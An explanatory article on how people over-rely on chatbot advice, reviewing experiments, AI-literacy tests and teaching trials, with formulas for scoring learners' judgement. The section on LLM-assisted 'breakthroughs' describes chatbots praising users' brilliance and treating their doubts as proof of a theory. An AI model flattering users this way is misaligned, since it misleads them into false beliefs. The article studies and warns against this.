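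This kind of evidence may work even better for language models than for people, because a tester can put 6,000 questions to a model but not to a family doctor. The record has to cover the kind of question the learner is asking, though, and preferably the same version of the model and users like the learner. A learner's own experience is a poor substitute when mistakes stay hidden. Learners notice a broken spreadsheet formula the same afternoon, but they may never find out that a chatbot overlooked a tax relief.

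### What a ready answer does to "I don't know"

People who lack evidence about an adviser can always suspend judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when a chatbot offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some also received advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

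The researchers chose questions for which the advice would be wrong, because if it had been right, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have been making sensible use of a good tool. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used saved wrong answers. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in a search engine. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

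| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (live model) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 (saved answers) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 (confidence ratings) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (reminders about money) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
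| 5 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It also made people more confident. In the third experiment, without money at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI got far fewer answers right.

The fall in correct answers is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know". If people had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer themselves, they would have got at least as many right as the others did. Some must have accepted a wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out.

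By these averages, a participant playing for money in the fourth experiment lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Anyone who wrote "I don't know" for all six would have lost nothing.

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, those who could consult the AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. They also said "I don't know" more often, though 8% is still far below 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues take the effect of money as a sign that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, rather than their ability to do so.

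The experiments don't measure how often chatbots mislead people. The researchers also put the six questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them failed the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Many people who stopped answering "I don't know" would have been right to do so had they used one of these models. The experiments don't show whether people are as likely to stop saying it when the advice is usually good. They probably are, since most participants had little way of knowing that the advice was bad.

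### When people could have caught the mistake

Hardly anyone can work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions whose answers they could check for themselves. The best-known question of this kind asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

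The three experiments involved 1,372 people, most of whom could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the questions, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

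People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Users who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. People who trusted AI more did this more, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test did it less. The term may be a little strong for a two-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, since people have good reason to put little effort into one.

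In the third experiment, people judged the chatbot's advice better when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious.

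That is encouraging for teachers, who can give immediate feedback for free. But the experiment combined feedback with payment, so we can't tell how much feedback would do alone. Wrong advice still did harm. The paid group got 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, and 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

### Users who overrate their own results

In the first of two studies in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI. They thought they had got 16.5 right, overestimating their score by about as much as the tool had improved it.

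The mistake may have come partly from overestimating ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who believes the adviser is nearly always right will expect a high score from following its advice.

Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. They were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence was no better than guessing. A second study of 452 people had similar results. It offered payment for accurate self-assessment and had its own comparison group without AI.

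People who reported more technical understanding of AI judged their own performance less accurately, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.21, or about 4% of the variation between people. The literacy questionnaire also covered critical appraisal of AI and practical skill, and neither had a significant link with accuracy. The finding that has attracted the most attention, that people with higher AI literacy judge themselves less accurately, therefore holds only for technical understanding. Participants also rated their own literacy, so people who are generous to themselves may have overrated both their knowledge of AI and their test score.

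Fernandes and colleagues therefore haven't shown that teaching people about AI makes them worse at judging themselves, but their result gives no reason to expect that technical knowledge will make them better at it. This is another reason to spend an hour on practice rather than on how models work.

### When deferring to the tool is reasonable

Some people will object that there is nothing wrong with following a chatbot whose answers are better informed than your own. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts may not be limited to human experts, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

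The paper's results support this more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people without it, even though half the chatbot's answers were deliberately wrong. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they went on using it in the same way, they would do better than people without it as long as more than about 36% of its answers were right. Similarly, participants in the law-school study would have scored slightly higher by copying ChatGPT every time, since it averaged 13.7 and they averaged 13.0.

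The objection is sound for a quiz, where everyone has to answer and a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank. Outside a quiz, the tool has to be better than the best available alternative, which includes asking someone else and doing nothing, so being better than the user is often not enough. A beginner who can name one mushroom in 20 should defer to a model that names 64% of them when labeling a photograph. But when deciding whether to eat the mushroom, the beginner can leave it alone or take it to an inspector.

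The user also needs a track record showing that the tool is better at this kind of question. If the record is good and the remaining risk is acceptable, the user should follow the tool, because overruling it on a hunch would be under-reliance.

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without working it out should also remember having done so. They can reasonably believe that the ball costs five cents because the chatbot gave that answer and is usually right about such things, and this leaves room for correction. They are justified in claiming to know the price only after doing the sum.

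### Discoveries that turn out not to be real

Some laypeople come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made an important scientific discovery. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) offers them advice in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI. The essay doesn't estimate how many people this has happened to, but it describes what their cases tend to have in common.

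Typically, the person has never published research in the field, which is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness. The chatbot has helped to develop the idea, perhaps by writing code or putting it into equations. The theory often contains new terminology and words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". The chatbot tells the person that the idea is a breakthrough, and may also praise their brilliance and treat their doubts as further proof of the theory.

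Someone who has spent weeks discussing an idea with a chatbot is like Goldman's novice, but with all the evidence coming from one adviser. The person can't assess the chatbot's equations, so their presence proves nothing, though it can feel like a check. The chatbot's agreement adds little, because the person has plainly been hoping for a yes. There is also no track record to consult. An intelligent person can easily end up in this position by asking sensible questions of an adviser that keeps agreeing.

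eggsyntax recommends three checks, in order of effort:

1. Give a written summary to a different leading model in a new account, or at least with memory and personal settings switched off. Ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose idea it is, and decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction that could fail, publicly record the prediction and the planned analysis, and then run the experiment.
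3. Write the shortest, clearest version possible and politely ask people in the field for comments.

The essay also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. Deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer also guards against dismissing it because it is unwelcome.

The first check is easy and removes one cause of error, the context that reveals what the user wants to hear. The second model is still not an independent expert, and a favourable reply would establish very little. The second check is much stronger, but one reader objected that it sets an unrealistic standard, since plenty of real science involves no new experiment. The reader suggested asking whether the person knows the current state of the field. That is a good question for a layperson because it is easier to answer honestly than "Is my theory true?"

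eggsyntax reports no trial of these checks, so nobody should assume that they change the minds of people who are already convinced. They may work better as something to learn beforehand. The essay also rejects the idea that a theory must be false because an AI helped with it. AI systems now make real discoveries, and in mathematics a proof checker can sometimes settle the matter whoever submits the proof.

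### Five habits for people who aren't experts

A course can turn all this into five habits:

1. Write your own answer before you ask.
2. Keep "I don't know" as a possible answer.
3. Explain the chatbot's answer back in your own words.
4. Name something that would show it is wrong.
5. Know which person to ask.

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord keeps the deposit because of scratches on the floor. A chatbot tells the tenant that landlords must return deposits within 14 days and that scratches count as ordinary wear.

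If the tenant had first written "I think it's a month, and I have no idea about scratches", the note would show which part of the chatbot's answer the tenant already had a view on and which part was new. It would also protect what the tenant already knew. Participants in the film experiments who gave up correct answers might have hesitated if they had written those answers down. But none of the three research teams tested this, and it could backfire, because a learner who has committed to an answer may defend it against a better one. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would have made them more accurate. Teachers should therefore present a difference between the two answers as a reason to check, without assuming that either is right.

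Letting people say "I don't know" was not enough in the film experiments. The option was always open, but people with AI hardly used it, and paying for accuracy increased its use only slightly. A teacher probably has to reward the answer openly, by giving it more marks than a wrong guess and praising it when it is appropriate. It also helps to offer a third choice between knowing and not knowing: "I'm relying on someone else, and this is why." The tenant could then write that the 14 days came from a chatbot and that nobody has confirmed them yet.

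Explaining the answer back can reveal how little of it the learner can support. If asked why the limit is 14 days, the tenant may only be able to reply that the chatbot said so. The learner has to give the explanation aloud or on paper, since people can feel able to explain something when they can't. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. None of the three teams' experiments included this exercise. One weakness is that a learner can fluently repeat a false explanation. A partner can make this harder by asking something the chatbot didn't cover, such as whether the rule would be the same for a rented room in the landlord's own home.

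Next, the tenant names something that would show the answer is wrong. This is easy for the deadline, because the official housing website might give a different number. For the scratches, the tenant may not be able to think of anything, which is useful to know because people who can't imagine what would count against an answer usually can't judge it. The evidence must also be available before the person acts on the answer. Falling ill would show that a mushroom wasn't edible, but too late to help. This habit is a small version of the second check for would-be discoverers, and it is just as untested here.

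The question about scratches is therefore better put to a person, perhaps at a tenants' advice service. Most of Goldman's kinds of evidence are more useful for judging people than chatbots. An adviser there has training that others have assessed, doesn't work for the landlord, and has probably seen how similar disputes ended. Hardwig points out that a lesser expert's opinion is still better than a layperson's, and that someone better informed can usually suggest whom to ask next, so the tenant doesn't need to find the best adviser in the country. If the experts disagree, a layperson can go back to "I don't know".

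The experiments didn't test whether knowing whom to ask improves decisions, but preparing for it takes little effort. In class, learners can write down names and numbers for health, money, law and anything else they are likely to ask a chatbot about. They should note what each contact is for, so that they don't call a poison centre with a routine question about leftover food. Learners who have nobody to ask about a subject, or can't afford the person they need, may be able to get help from a library or a free advice service. Otherwise, they can look for a step they could undo later, such as writing to the landlord to ask for the reasons before threatening to sue.

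Learners can compare pairs of short explanations, one correct and one with a crucial fact changed. Half the pairs should come from a subject the class knows, such as football, and half from one it doesn't, such as pensions. Learners choose the correct explanation or write "I can't tell", and the teacher gives the answer immediately, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Those who choose well on football but no better than chance on pensions can see from their own results that they need help with pensions, even if both sets of explanations seemed equally clear.

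## Testing whether learners can tell good answers from bad

A test of judgement has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because a learner who rejects everything would get full marks on a test made only of wrong answers. The teacher also has to count how often learners accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject right ones.

### Four possible outcomes

An answer can be right or wrong, and a learner can accept or reject it. Here are invented counts for a learner who judges 100 answers, 80 of them right:

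| | Learner accepts | Learner rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers the learner accepts, here 8/20 or 40%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers the learner rejects, here 8/80 or 10%. The overall score of 84% doesn't show this difference, and it is only slightly better than the 80% the learner would have scored by accepting every answer.

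Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, used this kind of test with 50 computing students. The students worked through 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. The researchers had written all the suggestions beforehand, eight sound and six flawed, and showed the problems in random order.

A learner who accepts a right answer isn't always relying on the tool, because they may have known the answer already. Some researchers therefore have people answer first, then show them the advice and see who changes their answer. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, object that students who are still learning a subject often have no first answer to record. A teacher can accept "I don't know" as a first answer in those cases. But writing an answer first may make learners more careful than they are at home,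 so the test could overstate how well they do there.

Real answers also don't always fit the table, because a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. Learners should therefore judge single factual claims rather than whole answers. They also need a third choice, "I can't tell", which the teacher counts separately for correct and incorrect claims. Without that choice, learners would have to guess when they are unsure, which the course has taught them not to do.

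### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose the learner in the table takes one of two courses. One only makes learners more suspicious, while the other improves their judgement.

| | Before | After the course that raises suspicion | After the course that improves judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
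| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Mistakes in 100 answers | 16 | 27 | 11 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.56 | 2.32 |

Both courses cut over-reliance by the same amount, so a teacher who reported only that rate would think them equally good. They differ in the last row, which gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell a signal from noise.

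In a simple model of how learners judge answers, each answer seems more or less sound, and the learner accepts every answer above some cut-off. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but a graph of how sound they seem would show two bell curves that overlap a good deal. The cut-off rises when the learner becomes more suspicious. When the learner becomes more discerning, the curves move apart, which increases d′, the distance between their peaks in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width).

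A teacher can calculate it from two numbers: *H*, the share of right answers the learner accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong answers the learner accepts. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, which the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV gives. If the two curves are equally wide, the cut-off lies *z*(*H*) below the peak for right answers and *z*(*F*) below the peak for wrong ones. The distance between the peaks is therefore:

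d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Before either course, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.40, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. A learner who accepts the same share of right and wrong answers has a d′ of zero, whether that share is 95% or 5%. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35.

The formula fails when a learner accepts all or none of the answers in a row of the table, because *z* has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells.

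### Scoring confidence

A learner who knows which of their own verdicts are shaky can check those and leave the rest. To measure this, the teacher has learners write down how sure they are of each verdict, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The learner who got 84 verdicts right out of 100 might have these results:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 points too low |
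| 80% | 30 | 24 (80%) | None |
| 100% | 50 | 46 (92%) | 8 points too high |

A simple calibration score, where zero is perfect, is the average gap, counting each verdict once: (20 × 10 + 30 × 0 + 50 × 8)/100 = 6 points. Comparing only average confidence (86%) with overall accuracy (84%) would make the learner look better, with a gap of just 2 points, because overconfidence in some verdicts partly cancels out underconfidence in others.

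A learner who got 84% of the verdicts right and wrote "84%" beside every one would have a perfect calibration score, but the ratings wouldn't show which verdicts to check. The calibration score should therefore be reported alongside d′, not instead of it.

If confidence counts towards a grade, learners may misstate it to score higher. A squared penalty, known as the Brier score, removes that incentive. A learner who states confidence *c* loses (1 − *c*)² points for a correct verdict and *c*² for a wrong one. If the real chance of being correct is *p*, the average loss is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which simplifies to (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so the best strategy is to report confidence honestly.

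### When extra suspicion is worth it

Most courses that make people reject more wrong answers will probably make them reject a few more right ones too. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Let *e* be the tool's error rate. Suppose training cuts the acceptance of wrong answers by *a* percentage points and raises the rejection of right ones by *b* points. For every 100 answers, the learner avoids *e* × *a* mistakes and makes (1 − *e*) × *b* new ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, training helps when *ea* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*, which means:

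*e* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 20 and *b* = 5, the break-even point is 5/25, or 20%. If the tool is wrong less often than that, the learner would have been better off without the course.

Accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does *k* times as much harm, the break-even point falls to *b*/(*ka* + *b*). With *k* = 5, that is 5/105, or about 5%. For example, 14% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were found to be wrong or outdated. At that error rate, the course would do more harm than good if both mistakes were equally harmful, but it would help if accepting a wrong answer were more than about one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

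The course that only raised suspicion had *a* = 25 and *b* = 20. It breaks even with a tool that is wrong 44% of the time if missing an error is as harmful as rejecting a correct answer, and about 14% of the time if missing an error is five times as harmful. With a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, the course would therefore make people worse at pub quizzes and better at questions about medicines.

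As tools improve, it takes a smaller rise in needless suspicion for a course to do more harm than good. If 1% of a tool's answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, a course that cuts the acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points does net harm if it raises the rejection of right ones by more than about 0.2 points.

The rule assumes that a learner who rejects a wrong answer avoids the mistake. That holds for the mushroom, which the picker can leave uneaten, but not for a question that someone has to answer. Zheng and colleagues studied 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during university quizzes in autumn 2023. They recorded whether the chatbot was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right. A student could ignore bad advice and still get the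 question wrong.

If only a share *s* of the rejected wrong answers leads to a better outcome, the break-even point when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful becomes *b*/(*sa* + *b*). With *s* at one half, it rises from 20% to 33%. Teaching people where to go after rejecting an answer raises *s*, so it can make a course worthwhile even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. The rule can also set the break-even point too high, because a learner who rejects a right answer and then finds it elsewhere loses only a few minutes.

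### Asking people or testing them

Most existing measures of AI literacy ask learners to rate themselves, which is much easier than testing them. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, 13 based on self-ratings and three on performance. None of the studies had examined measurement error, and without an estimate of it, no one can tell whether a small rise in a learner's score is real.

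Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and answered multiple-choice questions about using AI in realistic situations. Correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the differences in scores.

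Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but scored lower, and another of 59 who rated themselves low despite scoring near the average. When they separately analysed the 186 teachers with some AI training, the largest group rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the untrained teachers. Teachers were not randomly assigned to training, so the training may not be the cause. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt a course whose only evidence is that learners feel more capable afterwards.

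Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared people's overall self-ratings with their test scores. The average correlation was 0.055, with an uncertainty range from −0.047 to 0.156, so there may be no link. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire. Self-ratings from other questionnaires might match test scores more closely.

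*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025), one of the three, introduced a knowledge test called AICOS. The researchers started with 282 questions from existing tests and online courses and ended up with 51. Verí reports that among 514 German-speaking adults, AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings. The two tests therefore seem to measure much the same thing, and the self-ratings something else. On a 12-question version of AICOS, the typical German-speaking adult gets eight right.

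Knowledge tests are better evidence than self-ratings, but they don't show what people do with an actual answer. *GLAT* (2024) describes a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In a trial with 83 students, its scores predicted performance on chatbot tasks better than self-ratings did. Only four questions fall under evaluating and creating, the part of the test that deals with whether to trust an output. In one, an AI tool has summarised a paper on screen time and children's attention, and the options for the next step include accepting the summary, asking the AI for more detail and checking the original paper. Most people can probably pick the sensible option from a list, including many who would never open the paper.

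Other questions test vocabulary, such as the meaning of "token". Zhang and colleagues object that technical questions like these may show only that a teacher hasn't seen the terms before.

A questionnaire about habits may be more useful than one about ability. Verí describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues that covers how people verify AI output, how motivated they are to understand it and how they reflect on using it. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. But in Pitts and colleagues' experiment, self-rated AI literacy had no significant link with over-reliance or under-reliance, although a study of 50 people could easily miss a modest one.

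Pitts and colleagues also found that students who trusted the assistant more, or were more satisfied with it, had followed more of its flawed suggestions. Learners asked to rate how helpful they found a chatbot could therefore give the highest rating to the one that misled them most. Self-ratings are still the right way to measure confidence, provided the teacher compares them with performance.

### What PISA 2029 will measure

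The largest test of these skills so far will probably be the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. According to the OECD, each round covers mathematics, reading and science, plus one "innovative domain", which that year will be Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL).

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of what MAIL will cover, which the OECD will revise. The draft has five competences: reflecting and acting ethically, accessing and using digital content, analysing and evaluating it, participating and collaborating, and creating. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the testing time on analysing and evaluating, and another quarter on creating. Judging content therefore gets a much larger share than in the AILit Framework, although in MAIL this includes judging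 content made by people.

Students will answer short questions and complete longer simulated tasks. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues explain that short questions about abstract situations may not reveal what students would actually do, so the longer tasks let students choose their own tools and steps.

In the sample long task, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a news story through a chat program. The student opens the story in a simulated browser, runs searches, reads pages in new tabs and looks into who wrote them. The student then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links and supporting information. This tests lateral reading by having students do it. The test could also reveal under-reliance if the final version includes enough accurate stories.

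The sample has two weaknesses. The manager tells the student to verify the story, so the task tests whether students can check it but not whether they would think to do so unprompted. The three verdicts also leave out "I can't tell", which is sometimes the best answer a 15-year-old could give.

A short task called "Flag the Ad/AI" is more worrying. Students look at images, decide whether each is an advertisement or AI-generated, and justify their choice. If they have only the image, the task will reward judging by appearance, the skill that goes out of date fastest, and pictures chosen for the test in 2027 may look crude by 2029. A related task lets students check a photograph with a reverse image search, which is much closer to what they should do in life.

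Alongside the test, questionnaires may cover attitudes to AI, willingness to consider opposing evidence, and what students have learned about AI at school. IEA (2025) plans to test AI literacy slightly earlier, in the 2028 round of its international computer-literacy study, ICILS. Teachers still need their own tests because neither study will show whether a recent course worked.

### What can make the results misleading

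An unrealistic share of wrong answers is the easiest fault to overlook. In Pitts and colleagues' test, 43% of the suggestions were flawed. That is a reasonable way to collect enough mistakes, but it is far above a good chatbot's error rate on everyday questions. On a test with half the answers wrong, the earlier course with *a* = 20 and *b* = 5 raises the average score by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the same course lowers accuracy by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 points.

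A test with a realistic share of wrong answers may contain too few to measure how well learners spot them. At a 5% error rate, 20 answers would contain one mistake. It is better to include more wrong answers, report separately how often learners reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, and then calculate what those results would mean at the real error rate. This may somewhat overstate learners' ability, since people probably pay less attention when mistakes are rare.

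Even ten wrong answers are too few to grade one learner. Someone whose true over-reliance rate is 40% will, by chance, accept two or fewer of the ten about one time in six, and six or more about as often. A class of 30 gives 300 judgements, enough to give a fair idea of whether the course worked.

Learners who know that the teacher has planted errors will look for them much harder than they would at home. The teacher can measure their judgment better by hiding the test inside an ordinary task. For example, the class might use saved chatbot answers to write a leaflet about a local museum, while the teacher records which false claims reach the final version and which true ones learners needlessly threw out. The teacher should tell the class at the start of term that some exercises will contain errors, without saying which, and correct every false claim afterwards.

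Testing on the day of the course mostly measures whether learners remember what they have just heard. A second test a month or more later, with new answers to judge, is better evidence that they have formed a habit. Some learners will improve because they have taken a similar test before, so a comparison group should take both tests without taking the course.

Knowledge questions can go out of date, as pictures can. One item in *GLAT* is about whether a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. It tests whether people know about the "knowledge cutoff", the date after which a model has no training text. Someone whose chatbot searches the web has good reason to answer differently from someone who learned about chatbots in 2023, and may lose a mark because their knowledge is more current.

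Invented errors can also mislead. Some of the flawed suggestions in Pitts and colleagues' test had missing parentheses, a mistake current models rarely make. And if a teacher scatters false claims at random, knowing that models are more often wrong about obscure facts than famous ones doesn't help learners find them. A better test uses real mistakes collected from a current chatbot and replaced every year. Collecting them also gives the teacher the error rate used in the break-even rule. If the chatbot makes ten mistakes in answering 300 typical questions, its error rate on such questions is about 3%.

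## Choosing a teaching format: what the trials found

Few researchers have given learners a test that counts both kinds of mistake. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the case for training teachers in AI literacy rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They went further by studying what 87 educators in higher education did after taking their online course. The educators built 214 chatbots, and the researchers analysed more than 17,000 messages sent over a year and a half. This doesn't show what the educators would have done without the training. Trials that compare people who had some teaching with people who had less or none are more useful for choosing a format.

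### Giving people something to read

A short text is the easiest format to distribute, since a school can email it to every pupil. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, got a text that took about four minutes to read. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and advised students to ask more than once and verify facts. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

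Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
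| Right advice rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |

The small drop in accepted wrong advice could easily be chance, but the rise in rejected right advice was statistically significant. If we take these figures at face value and apply the break-even rule for extra suspicion, the text does more good than harm only if the tool is wrong more than about 71% of the time. The group averages give a d′ of 0.73 without the full text and 0.37 with it, so students who read it were, if anything, worse at telling right advice from wrong.

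Rejecting wrong advice didn't help students much either. They saw wrong advice 144 times and answered correctly 22 times, about 15%. They rejected the advice in 69 of those cases, but then picked the right option only 32% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

The trial was tiny, and its design made rejecting correct advice look as harmful as possible. The four options never included ChatGPT's answer, so a student who rejected a correct answer to solve the puzzle alone was bound to get it wrong. Still, the students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so an end-of-course feedback form would have made the teaching look successful.

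Telling students to take their time might not have helped, because those who spent longer on a piece of advice were less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which short texts worked better. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that a system performs worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments. The students' age may also matter, and a trial with 36 people could miss a moderate benefit, so the Estonian result is a reason for caution about short texts but does not show that they fail.

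Reading about AI can make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment with programmers, mentions a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI delegated to it at a rate 14.1 percentage points higher. That was probably sensible, because the AI improved people's results on average.

Short materials may work better when they separate risky questions from safe ones. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education to see an animation about asking it health questions, a set of images on the same subject, or neither. The participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

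| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier questions, such as whether symptoms call for a doctor | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Safer questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Although trust fell, people became more cautious only about the risky questions and stayed just as willing to ask the safe ones, which is what a teacher should want. But participants only stated their intentions and did not ask ChatGPT anything during the trial. They answered soon after seeing materials that made the preferred answers fairly obvious, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that intentions may not carry over into behaviour.

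### Warning people to be careful

Many chatbots warn users that their answers may be wrong, and a teacher can easily give the same warning. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or pictures into real and generated ones, with advice that the researchers had made up and presented as AI output. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell steadily to about 45%, and then recovered.

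All participants heard that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. Half were also urged to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The cautioned group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% in the other group, and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 85.9%. The instruction didn't improve their overall performance, and they seem to have gained slightly less from right advice. They knew they should sometimes doubt the AI but had little information about when to do so.

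*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar result while the advice is on screen. People classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. Those who knew that the AI could make errors misclassified these patterns 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. The warning seems to have helped more later, when people classified patterns without advice. Those who had been warned carried over less of the AI's mistake, with an error rate of 15% compared with 24% for the others.

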